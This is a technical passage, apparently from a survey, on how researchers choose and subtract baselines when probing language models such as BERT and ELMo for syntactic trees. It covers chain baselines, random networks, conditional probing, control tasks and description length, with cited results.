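Kim and colleagues added their bias openly, but other parsers had a similar bias that was easy to miss. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examined an algorithm used to extract trees from PRPN and ON-LSTM, two recurrent language models designed to discover phrases. The algorithm scores each word and splits the sentence just before the highest-scoring word, which must then combine with everything to its right.

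This makes some trees impossible. For example, the algorithm cannot produce *((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))*, because the second part begins with a two-word phrase and the algorithm has to split off *grow* alone. It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees over five words, but the share of trees it can produce falls towards zero as sentences get longer. It also favours phrases at the end of the sentence. With random scores, it is twice as likely to group the last three words of a longer sentence as the first three.

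Dyer and colleagues then applied the algorithm to an ordinary LSTM, scoring each word by how much the network forgets there. The LSTM's F1 on the Penn Treebank's test section was 47.0, close to the 47.7 of the specialised ON-LSTM. When they used a mirror image of the algorithm, which favours left-branching trees, the same LSTM's F1 fell to 33.8, below the right-branching baseline.

The 13-point drop probably overstates the effect of the bias. With random scores, the original algorithm reached 19.9, compared with 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly, so the bias adds little by itself. The mirrored version also places the highest-scoring word at the end of the left part instead of the start of the right part. If an LSTM forgets most when it reads the first word of a new phrase, the mirrored version splits the sentence in the wrong place. Even so, the experiment shows that an F1 of 47 can depend heavily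 on the choice of parser.

In 2023, Ishii and Miyao tested three unsupervised parsers, PRPN, URNNG and DIORA, on English, Japanese and versions of both altered to minimise any preference for one branching direction. According to *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025), they found a right-branching bias in PRPN and URNNG but little in DIORA.

### Why random weights are easier to beat than word order

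Without a trained probe, networks with random weights are a weak baseline. Random XLNet is only two points better than random trees, and random BERT does worse than either directed chain. For Perturbed Masking, much of this is because attention is nearly uniform, so hiding a word changes the vectors at all other positions by about the same amount. The impact matrix therefore contains almost no information about which words belong together, and there is no probe to extract word order from the position vectors.

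A large lead over random weights shows that training changed the model in a way that helps the rule find trees, but the change need not involve syntax. A model that had learned only that nearby words help predict one another could easily beat random weights without recovering anything beyond word order.

The directed chain and the right-branching tree test whether word order alone could explain the scores of trees read out without a trained probe. These trees often beat the two baselines by only a small margin. Beating them shows that the model contributes something besides word order, but that could still come from word identity, for which Perturbed Masking has no baseline. If the trees fail to beat the baselines, the model may still encode the parse tree in a form that the fixed extraction rule does not detect.

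To let the rule adapt, Kim and colleagues trained a linear layer on gold trees to predict the gaps from XLNet-base. F1 rose from 40.1 to 65.1 for the pretrained model at its best layer, and from 20.1 to 41.2 for the model with random weights, enough to beat the right-branching baseline. The pretrained model's lead grew only slightly, from 20 points to 24.

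## How the baselines shift with language, annotation and probe

A baseline's score depends on the treebank and the probe as well as the input. The chain scores 48.9% on English newspaper text annotated with Stanford Dependencies, and its score changes with the language or annotation scheme. The scores of static vectors and untrained networks also change with the probe.

### Eleven languages

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) trained structural probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, all with Universal Dependencies trees. One of its two baselines was the chain. The other kept the model's trained word and position embeddings but gave the attention layers random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The table shows UUAS for each language, ordered from the weakest chain baseline to the strongest.

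| Language | Chain (%) | Random layers (%) | Trained model (%) | Lead over chain | Lead over random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| German | 42.8 | 55.2 | 83.4 | 40.6 | 28.2 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 55.3 | 79.4 | 34.8 | 24.1 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 26.4 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
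| Latvian | 47.0 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 30.1 | 24.1 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 43.2 | 70.7 | 18.1 | 27.5 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 53.2 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 15.7 | 23.0 |

The trained score's lead over the chain is generally larger in languages where the chain scores low. The lead is below 20 points in Arabic, Indonesian and Farsi, but about 35 to 41 points in English, German, Spanish, Czech and French. This is partly because a lower baseline leaves a larger lead even if the trained score stays the same. Chinese is the exception, because its chain score is low but its trained score is the lowest of all.

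The lead over the random layers shows no such pattern and varies much less, from 20.1 to 28.2 points. English has the weakest chain but a smaller lead over the random layers than Farsi, where the chain is strong. The lead probably varies less because the random-layer and trained-model probes learn from the same treebank and use the same word embeddings. A small treebank or poor embeddings would lower both scores, while the chain needs neither training nor embeddings.

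Chi and colleagues subtract the stronger baseline in each language, which gives an average lead of 22 points. The chain is the stronger baseline in Arabic, Farsi, Indonesian and Chinese. Subtracting the stronger baseline is cautious within each language but makes languages hard to compare, because the baseline differs between them. The lead is 15.7 points in Arabic and 22.7 in English, but over the random layers the two languages have almost equal leads. Similarly, the lead averages 24.3 points for Czech, English, French, German and Spanish and 20.1 for the other six languages, but over the random layers alone the averages are 24.3 and 23.7.

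The results also depend on the metric. On distance correlation, the random layers beat the chain in all eleven languages. Farsi has the largest remainder on this metric, at 0.202, but the second smallest on UUAS.

Chi and colleagues left out the input layer because Hewitt and Manning had found static embeddings to be a weak baseline. But Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo0, which has no word order information, whereas multilingual BERT's input layer normally includes position. Arps and colleagues found that random layers always scored below the input layer in their five-language results. The input layer may therefore be a stronger baseline than the random layers, in which case multilingual BERT's lead over the random layers probably overstates its advantage somewhat.

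In another experiment, Chi and colleagues trained a probe on ten languages and tested it on the eleventh. Its average UUAS was 70.4%, still 15.5 points above the stronger baseline, though the lead was only 7.1 points in Chinese. The probe was not trained on the test language's treebank, so its lead cannot come from learning there which words tend to attach to which.

### Annotation and adjacent edges

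The phrase *president of IBM* shows how annotation affects the chain. In Stanford Dependencies, *of* attaches to *president* and *IBM* attaches to *of*. Both edges join neighbours, so the chain gets both right. In Universal Dependencies, *of* attaches to *IBM*, but *IBM* attaches to *president*, two positions away, so the chain gets only one edge right. On Collins's full sentence about John Smith, the chain's score falls from five of nine edges to four.

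Both trees contain the edge between *of* and *IBM*, in opposite directions, so UUAS scores it the same in both. The difference in score comes from the edge that connects the phrase to the rest of the sentence. Making the preposition the head raises the chain's score only if the phrase comes right after the word it modifies. In *chased the cat from the room*, the connecting edge spans three positions with *from* as the head and five with *room*, so the chain misses it either way.

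The chain scores 41.5% in the table, 7.4 points lower than on the Penn Treebank, although both scores are for English. The treatment of prepositions probably accounts for some of the gap, but web text also differs from newspaper text.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two annotation schemes, Universal Dependencies and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), on the same sentences in 13 languages. SUD differs by making prepositions, auxiliaries and similar function words the heads. They trained distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT and on a separate ELMo model for each language. To build a directed tree, they allowed a word to be another's head only if it had the smaller predicted depth, then chose the tree with the smallest total distance.

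On average, the probes fitted Universal Dependencies better than SUD, by 3 points of UAS at BERT's seventh layer and by 4 points with a weighted average of all layers. The difference exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but in some layers the probes fitted SUD better for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Supervised parsers did almost equally well on both schemes, with a UAS of 89.9% and 89.6%, so SUD trees do not seem harder to learn in general. The best predictor of the difference was tree height, the number of edges from the root to the deepest word. The more a language's trees increased in height under SUD, the better the probe fitted Universal Dependencies relative to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82.

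Kulmizev and colleagues did not subtract a chain or an untrained network from these scores. Dependencies are slightly shorter in SUD, averaging 3.00 positions against 3.14 in Universal Dependencies, so the chain probably scores higher in SUD. Subtracting it would then widen the advantage of Universal Dependencies. Word identity is also unlikely to explain this advantage, because in ELMo the advantage appears on average only in the top layer, not in the static input layer.

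A method without a trained probe gave the opposite result. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) built trees for English sentences and reports that the same trees score 59.0% UUAS against SUD and 46.4% against Universal Dependencies. These scores are only 3.0 and 2.1 points above the method's own comparison scores, respectively, so most of the gap between the schemes was already there. An extraction rule that tends to link nearby words would better match a scheme with shorter edges. A trained probe can learn either scheme's conventions from its training trees, which may be why the two studies disagree. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) treats the study by Kulmizev and colleagues as a warning that a high score on one treebank does not show that a model encodes that treebank's trees.

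#### Punctuation and sentence length

Counting punctuation adds edges that the chain often misses. In Universal Dependencies, both commas in *John Smith, the president of IBM, announced his resignation yesterday* attach to *president*, and the full stop attaches to *announced*. None of these three edges joins adjacent tokens, so the chain's score falls from four edges out of nine (44%) to four out of twelve (33%). A probe's score that includes punctuation therefore can't be compared with a chain score that excludes it.

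Short sentences raise the score that any method can get by chance, because a random tree contains a larger share of their edges. They can also hide differences between annotation schemes. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the probe was equally accurate on UD and SUD for sentences of up to ten words, but its accuracy on SUD fell faster as sentences grew longer.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built a baseline that chooses a tree from sentence length alone. They grouped the training sentences of an English web treebank by length, counted how often each pair of positions formed an edge, and found the tree with the highest total count for each length. For sentences of more than 40 words, which were too rare for reliable counts, they used the chain. These are the best trees that a probe with access only to positions could learn from the training data. On ordinary sentences, a structural probe on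 BERT-large beat this baseline by only 0.078 in distance correlation.

### Stronger probes

A stronger probe extracts more information from its input, whether that information is learned syntax or only word order and identity. A higher score for the trained model therefore does not show that its lead over the baseline has grown, because the baseline may have risen too.

#### A parser's loss

The parser-style probe of Hall Maudslay and colleagues differs from the structural probe only in its loss, which for a sentence is

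total predicted length of the gold tree − total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree

This measure is zero when the two trees are the same. The structural probe has to approximate every distance in the sentence, while the parser-style probe only has to place linked words near each other and unlinked words further apart. Both probes used the final layer of multilingual BERT, in Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish.

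The parser-style probe beat the structural probe on UUAS in seven of these nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but had a lower distance correlation in all nine. Hall Maudslay and colleagues then recomputed the correlation using distances along the recovered trees instead of the raw predictions. The average difference shrank to 0.0006, which suggests that most of the structural probe's advantage came from pairs of words whose distances the parser's loss did not require it to predict accurately.

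They reported no chain, static or untrained baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 11.1 points would remain after subtracting one. The new loss should help some baselines too. A structural probe trained on positions can score below the chain because the median tree distance may be the same for neighbours as for words two apart. The parser's loss avoids this by directly favouring the pairs that most often form edges. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell later trained this type of probe on their input-layer and fastText baselines, and saw the baselines' high scores as a reason for caution about claims that these models know syntax.

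#### A non-linear distance

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the same number of parameters but replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 · exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. UUAS on multilingual BERT rose in all six languages they tested. The gain was 4.8 points in English, from 58.0% to 62.8%, and ranged from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

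The formula suggests a simpler explanation. The new distance always increases with the old one, so for any given B both probes rank the word pairs in the same order and recover the same tree. The gain must therefore come from training, which leads to a different B. The new distance also cannot exceed 2. Training can bring linked words to a distance of about 1 but only push all other pairs towards 2, however far apart they are in the tree. Like the parser's loss, this mainly separates near pairs from far ones. White and colleagues note that their probe gives less weight to distant words, and it had the highest distance correlation in only two of the six languages.

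They also tried two other non-linear distances, but tested all four probes only on trained multilingual BERT. If the new probe beats the linear one because its training objective is better, it could also raise an untrained network's score. The gap between the trained and untrained networks might then grow by less than the trained network's score.

#### Hyperbolic space

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, moved the probe to hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. On the Penn Treebank, their probe raised the UUAS of BERT-large's layer 16 from 81.7% to 85.9%, while the score of ELMo0, the static baseline, fell from 26.8% to 25.8%. They took this to mean that the probe is more sensitive to syntax without being a better parser.

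ELMo0 is a weak test of that claim because its static vectors allow only one distance for each pair of words, whatever the geometry. Chen and colleagues did not include Proj0, the random recurrent layer that scored 59.8% in 2019. It would have been a stricter test because its vectors contain context that a better probe might use.

They also list the chain as a baseline, at 48.9% for the ordinary probe and 45.7% for the hyperbolic one. A fixed chain should score the same under any probe, so the 45.7% probably comes from a probe trained on vectors that contain only positions. If so, it is close to the experiment that otherwise seems to be missing from the literature, and it supports the expectation that such a probe can score slightly below the chain.

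#### A probe that can mix words

The same study has the clearest example of a baseline rising with the probe. Chen and colleagues added a GRU, a trainable recurrent layer, between the word vectors and the probe, which let the probe itself combine information from different words. The table shows UUAS for probes that learned distance and depth together.

| Probe | Positions only (%) | ELMo0 (%) | ELMo, layer 1 (%) | BERT-base, layer 7 (%) | BERT's lead over ELMo0 |
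|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4 | 20.1 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 53.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 45.1 | 19.3 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary with GRU | 46.7 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 10.9 |
| Hyperbolic with GRU | 46.3 | 74.1 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 12.7 |

With the ordinary probe, the GRU raised ELMo0's score by 48.3 points and BERT's by 5.5, which cut BERT's lead over ELMo0 by about four fifths. ELMo's first layer overtook BERT. The GRU barely helped the position-only baseline, which can still produce only one tree for each sentence length.

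Since the choice of probe has such a large effect, Pimentel and colleagues compared inputs using many parsers of varying complexity as probes. They measured complexity by how well each parser could memorise randomly shuffled heads, and combined it with accuracy into a single score that is higher when simple probes can parse well from an input. BERT's advantage over static fastText vectors still depended on the language. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. The gap was smaller in Turkish, at 0.39 to 0.35, and in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, at 0.27 to 0.25.

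### What a comparable baseline must share

Taking a baseline from another study is risky because scores for the same model can differ widely between studies. Chi and colleagues report a UUAS of 80.1% for multilingual BERT on an English web treebank. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, trained a structural probe with default settings on the same model and treebank, and scored 65.5%. White and colleagues' linear probe, using the model's final layer and at most 12,000 sentences for training and testing combined, reached 58.0% on English, only 0.6 points above Chi and colleagues' random-layer baseline.

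The same problem affects recent models. Chen and Chin report peak scores of 56% to 67% for 13 models on the English web treebank, all below the score of the much smaller multilingual BERT in Chi and colleagues' study. The probes and settings differ, so this does not show that the newer models encode less syntax.

A baseline and the main result should therefore use the same test sentences, annotation scheme, treatment of punctuation and method for turning scores into trees. The choice of that method alone can lower Perturbed Masking's score by more than its lead over the chain. If a baseline needs a probe, the training sentences should also match.

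The probes should have the same form and loss, but their best settings may differ. Chi and colleagues found that raising a probe's rank above 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve results for trained multilingual BERT. An untrained network might need more dimensions, since training has not gathered the useful information into a few directions. Fixing the rank at the trained model's best value could therefore understate the baseline. Giving every input the same range of ranks and the same amount of tuning is fairer.

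Hall Maudslay and Cotterell came close to this. For each input, including fastText with positions, they ran ten random trials over rank, learning rate and dropout. However, they repeated the search at seven layers of each language model and kept the best layer, so they had more chances to find a good setting for the trained models than for the fastText baseline. Choice of layer may matter less for some untrained networks. Chi and colleagues found that their random-layer baseline scored about the same at every layer, so using layer 7 throughout probably did not disadvantage it.

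## Subtracting a baseline from a probe score

Even when a probe and a baseline share a treebank, metric and training procedure, researchers can compare their scores by the difference, the ratio, or the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. The same results can rank differently depending on the measure.

### Three ways to compare two scores

Let s be the probe's score and b the baseline's, both in percent.

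- The raw difference, s − b, is the remainder in percentage points.
- The share b/s is the baseline's score as a fraction of the probe's.
- The normalised gain, (s − b)/(100 − b), is the remainder as a fraction of what the baseline misses.

Hewitt and Manning reported a best UUAS of 82.5%, for BERT-large. This is 33.6 points above the chain's 48.9%, a difference of about 15,900 of the 47,332 edges in the test section. The chain's score is 59% of BERT-large's. The chain misses 51.1% of the edges, so the normalised gain is 33.6/51.1, or 66%.

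The table applies the three measures to the 2019 results and to the English scores that Arps and colleagues obtained with DepProbe.

| Trained vectors | Baseline | Metric | s | b | s − b | b/s (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | ELMo0 | UUAS | 82.5 | 26.8 | 55.7 | 32 | 76 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | Chain | UUAS | 82.5 | 48.9 | 33.6 | 59 | 66 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | Proj0 | UUAS | 82.5 | 59.8 | 22.7 | 72 | 56 |
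| ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo0 | UUAS | 77.0 | 26.8 | 50.2 | 35 | 69 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Chain | UUAS | 77.0 | 48.9 | 28.1 | 64 | 55 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Proj0 | UUAS | 77.0 | 59.8 | 17.2 | 78 | 43 |
| Multilingual BERT | All weights random | UAS | 74.2 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 51 | 59 |
| Multilingual BERT | Trained embeddings, random layers | UAS | 74.2 | 41.9 | 32.3 | 56 | 56 |
| Multilingual BERT | Input layer | UAS | 74.2 | 45.6 | 28.6 | 61 | 53 |

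The choice of baseline has a large effect on the remainder. Using Proj0 instead of the chain cuts BERT-large's remainder by a third. For multilingual BERT, subtracting the score of the input layer, the strongest of the three baselines, leaves 28.6 points, while subtracting only the fully random network's score would leave 36.4.

The formula matters most when baselines differ, as they do between languages. In the eleven-language study by Chi and colleagues, the trained model beat the chain by 22.1 points in Chinese and 19.2 in Indonesian. But the chain misses fewer edges in Indonesian, so the normalised gain is higher there, at 43% compared with 40% in Chinese.

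The share b/s compares totals, so 59% does not mean that the chain and the probe have the same correct edges. Even a useless baseline has a share above zero. A random tree, with a UUAS of about 9%, reaches 11% of BERT-large's score. The normalised gain is measured against a perfect score, which may be unreachable because gold trees contain some errors and arbitrary choices. If the highest achievable UUAS were 95%, BERT-large's gain over the chain would be 73% instead of 66%.

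None of these formulas makes UUAS and UAS comparable. Multilingual BERT's lead of 28.6 points over its input layer is close to ELMo's lead of 28.1 over the chain, but only UAS counts direction. Counting direction alone cuts the chain's score on the Penn Treebank from about 49% to about 26%.

### A lower bound on non-adjacent edges

The chain's score is the share of gold edges that join adjacent words, so at most 48.9 of BERT-large's 82.5 points can come from those edges. At least 33.6 points must come from the 51.1% of edges that join words further apart. The probe therefore finds at least 66% of the non-adjacent edges, while the chain finds none.

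This minimum assumes that the probe found every adjacent edge. If it missed a tenth of them, it must have found 75% of the non-adjacent ones to reach the same score. Under the original assumption, the minimum is 55% for ELMo's first layer, 21% for Proj0 and 5% for Decay0. The calculation gives no useful minimum for ELMo0, which scores lower than the chain.

The bound equals the normalised gain, and the reasoning works for any baseline. If a probe scores s and the baseline scores b, the probe must have found edges worth at least s − b points that the baseline missed. BERT-large therefore recovers at least 56% of the edges that Proj0 misses. Unlike with other baselines, we know which edges the chain misses without looking at its trees.

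A high minimum rules out the chain as an explanation for the probe's score, but it doesn't rule out the other baselines. For example, Proj0 recovers at least a fifth of the non-adjacent edges, and any learned syntax it has comes from its static embeddings.

### Why baselines do not add up

It may seem natural to subtract the contributions of word order, word identity and random mixing one after another. For BERT-large this gives

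82.5 − 48.9 − 26.8 − 59.8 = −53.0

The result is impossible because the baselines find many of the same edges. In *The dog chased the cat*, the chain finds three of the four gold edges, and the static probe worked through earlier finds two or three. These counts add up to five or six, but the tree has only four edges. Both methods find the edge between *dog* and *chased*, for example, so subtracting both scores subtracts that edge twice.

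Proj0 overlaps with the other baselines even more, because its input is ELMo0 and its trees mostly stay close to the chain.

The opposite error is also possible, because some edges can be recovered only by combining word order and word identity. In *The dog quickly chased the small cat*, the second *the* attaches to *cat*. Word order alone suggests one of its neighbours, *chased* or *small*. Word identity alone suggests a noun, but doesn't distinguish *dog* from *cat*. A probe with both can pick the nearest noun, *cat*. Neither baseline finds this edge, so it would remain after subtracting both and might look like learned syntax.

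The scores alone show only that the chain and ELMo0 together cover between 48.9% and 75.7% of the gold edges, depending on how much they overlap. BERT-large must therefore find at least 6.8% of the gold edges that both of them miss, but a more exact figure requires comparing the trees edge by edge.

A fairer comparison uses one strong baseline that combines the individual ones. For each word, researchers could concatenate its static embedding, a vector for its position and the output of a random network, then train the usual probe on the result. Setting the matching columns of B to zero removes the effect of any part of this vector, so with enough training data, the probe should do about as well as the best single baseline or better.

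Subtracting only the stronger of two baselines, as Chi and colleagues did, avoids subtracting their overlap twice, but it overstates the remainder if a combined baseline would score higher. Proj0 is the closest to a combined baseline in the 2019 experiment, but its information about word order fades with distance.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the scores of two separate probes can also hide the information about context that a model's deeper layers add. Those layers may lose some of the word identity information in the input layer, which lowers the trained score.

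*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Suppose that word identity determines the part of speech for 90% of words and the representation encodes it for the other 10%. A probe on the baseline scores 90%, while a probe on the representation scores 10% plus any correct guesses on the remaining words. Subtracting the baseline gives nearly −80 points, although the representation contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

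Their solution is to give the probe both inputs. Let b be the baseline's vector for a word and h the model's vector. Conditional probing joins them end to end and measures

score on [b; h] − score on [b; 0]

where 0 is a vector of zeros that stands in for h. In the example, the probe scores 100% with both vectors and 90% with the baseline alone, so the representation adds 10 points. It no longer has to repeat what the baseline already contains.

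The method estimates usable information, also called V-information, a concept that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It depends on a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear classifiers. For a property Y and an input R, the V-entropy H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any probe in the family can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. A probe that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 has an average of 2 bits, and a perfect probe has 0. The usable information that h adds to b is the reduction in this quantity:

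I_V(h → Y | b) = H_V(Y | b) − H_V(Y | b, h)

This cannot be negative in theory, because the family must include probes that ignore h. An estimate can still fall below zero if the probe trains poorly.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, using the input layer as the baseline and linear classifiers as probes. The table shows two of their ELMo results, in bits.

| Property | Layer | Ordinary subtraction | Conditional probing |
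|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 classes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Part of speech, 17 classes | 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dependency label | 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Conditioning on the input layer halves the gap between ELMo's two layers for parts of speech and reduces it by more than a quarter for dependency labels. Part of the second layer's apparent weakness therefore comes from losing information that the input layer already has. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that the input layer lacks persists into much later layers than ordinary subtraction suggests. At ELMo's first layer, conditioning changes the result for dependency labels by only 0.01 bits, so ordinary subtraction works well there.

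The study also covered finer part-of-speech classes, named entities and sentiment, but not whole trees. Extending the method to the structural probe is straightforward. The predicted distance between words i and j becomes

‖B₁(bᵢ − bⱼ) + B₂(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where B₁ and B₂ are the two halves of the probe's matrix. Replacing the model's vectors with zeros leaves an ordinary structural probe on the baseline, and the difference in UUAS shows what the model adds. That difference would not be in bits, because the structural probe predicts distances instead of probabilities.

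#### Whole trees in bits

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured usable information for whole trees. Their probe has the same form as a transformer's attention head and gives every possible edge a weight. The probability of a tree is the product of its edge weights, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. The matrix–tree theorem lets them compute that sum without listing the trees.

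An average English sentence has an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from multilingual BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained transformer. Like the structural probe, a symmetric version scores a pair of words the same in both directions, and it extracted at most 23 bits. A structural probe may therefore miss much of the tree information that an attention head could use.

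The comparison with the untrained transformer is still ordinary subtraction. Training the same probe on the trained and untrained vectors together would show how many bits of information pretraining adds about the tree.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) changes the task instead of the vectors, which the baselines so far change. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random answer that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising which answer goes with which word.

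The control task for dependency heads randomly assigns each word one of three rules, which it follows in every sentence: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity means that the probe can memorise well enough to make its score on the real task hard to interpret.

The table compares two probes that predict dependency heads on the Penn Treebank. One is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, and the other is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

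| Vectors | Bilinear: accuracy (%) | Bilinear: selectivity | Network: accuracy (%) | Network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

With Proj0, both probes are more accurate on the random rules than on real syntax. With the bilinear probe, ELMo's second layer leads Proj0 by only 4.6 points in accuracy but by 10.5 in selectivity, because words are harder to identify from the second layer's vectors. The network is more accurate than the bilinear probe on all three inputs, but it also memorises the random rules better. Using the network instead of the bilinear probe reduces the first layer's accuracy lead over Proj0 from 9.8 points to 6.0.

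Selectivity is a difference between accuracies on two unrelated tasks, so a value of 6.7 does not mean that 6.7% of the heads come from learned syntax. It also depends on how the probe is trained. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, raised the bilinear probe's selectivity on ELMo's first layer from 6.6 to 16.7. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 for the probe without dropout, but their table assigns it to the version with dropout.)

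The control task does not apply directly to a structural probe. The task's random rules do not necessarily form a tree, and a structural probe always places a word at distance 0 from itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. But speakers also have to memorise much of their language, including its words. This objection is weaker when the goal is to find out what a model's vectors encode about sentence structure, since a probe that memorises words can score well even when the vectors contain little structure.

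### Description length

Another approach measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes a setup in which one person has the word vectors and the correct labels, and another has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits the first person must send for the second to recover every label. The message is short if a simple rule predicts the labels from the vectors.

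A probe with probability p for the correct label makes it possible to send that label in −log₂ p bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, and Voita and Titov account for its cost in two ways:

- The variational code adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision are cheap to send.
- The online code sends the labels in growing blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A probe that learns from few examples yields a short code.

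The online code extends Zhang and Bowman's approach of varying the amount of data used to train the classifier. It sums the code lengths obtained as the training set grows, rather than relying on a single training set size.

Voita and Titov tested the method on dependency labels, giving the probe both words of each edge. Their baseline was ELMo with random layers above its trained input layer.

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
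|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, input layer | 80.9 | 175 | 158 |
| Random first layer | 90.3 | 106 | 103 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 94.0 | 74 | 80 |

The trained layer is only 3.7 points more accurate than the random one, but the random layer's online code is 43% longer. Code length appears to separate the layers much more clearly, but the accuracy gap is also large in relative terms, since the random layer makes 62% more errors (9.7% of labels compared with 6.0%).

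Relative to the input layer, the random layer achieves 72% of the trained layer's gain in accuracy and 68% of its reduction in online code length, so the two measures nearly agree. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one. This is true of compression, the length of a code that uses no vectors divided by the actual code length, which rises from 6.4 at the input layer to 10.5 with random layers and 15.1 with trained ones. The apparent size of the gain left after subtracting the random baseline therefore again depends on the formula.

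Description length is more useful for detecting memorisation. On parts of speech, a probe on ELMo's input layer was more accurate on the control task than on the real one, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%, but the control task needed a much longer online code, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Voita and Titov did not test a control task for dependencies or measure the description length of whole trees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses their method.

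### The information-theoretic objection

The 2020 study by Pimentel and colleagues also questions whether probing can reveal anything about a model at all. They define the goal of probing as measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a linguistic property T and a model's vectors R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H is uncertainty in bits. Unlike usable information, mutual information places no limit on the probe.

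Their argument has two steps. First, BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and no computation can add information about the sentence's syntax, so the vectors contain at most as much of this information as the sentence does. Second, two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so a powerful enough decoder could recover the sentence from them. The vectors therefore contain at least as much information as the sentence, and the two amounts must be equal.

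The argument also applies to an untrained network, such as Proj0, that gives every sentence different vectors. A perfect probe would do as well on Proj0 as on BERT, so subtracting the baseline would leave zero. The same is true of static embeddings presented in order, because they amount to the sentence itself. A perfect probe could still gain from seeing the whole sentence instead of one word, but that gain would reflect a property of the language, not of BERT.

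Pimentel and colleagues used powerful probes to estimate how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText's static embeddings. For English dependency labels, the initial uncertainty was 4.48 bits, which fell to 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT. They report the difference of 0.55 bits as 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest share in any of eleven languages. This makes BERT's contribution look minor, but the normalised gain, which divides the difference by the uncertainty that remained with fastText, is 55%.

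For parts of speech, the estimated gain was zero or negative in six of the eleven languages, although the true gain cannot be negative. The researchers attribute these estimates to limited training data, which made it hard for the probe to extract the information in BERT's vectors.

Hou and Sachan (2021) faced a related problem in *Bird's Eye* when they estimated the mutual information between word vectors and whole parse trees. They rescaled their estimate so that random noise scores 0 and the tree itself scores 1, a form of normalised gain with noise as the baseline. BERT scored higher than two kinds of static embeddings, and BERT-large's score declined in its upper layers. If every layer contains the same information as the sentence, the true value cannot decline, so the drop must reflect how much their estimator, a small neural network, could extract.

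#### Ease of extraction

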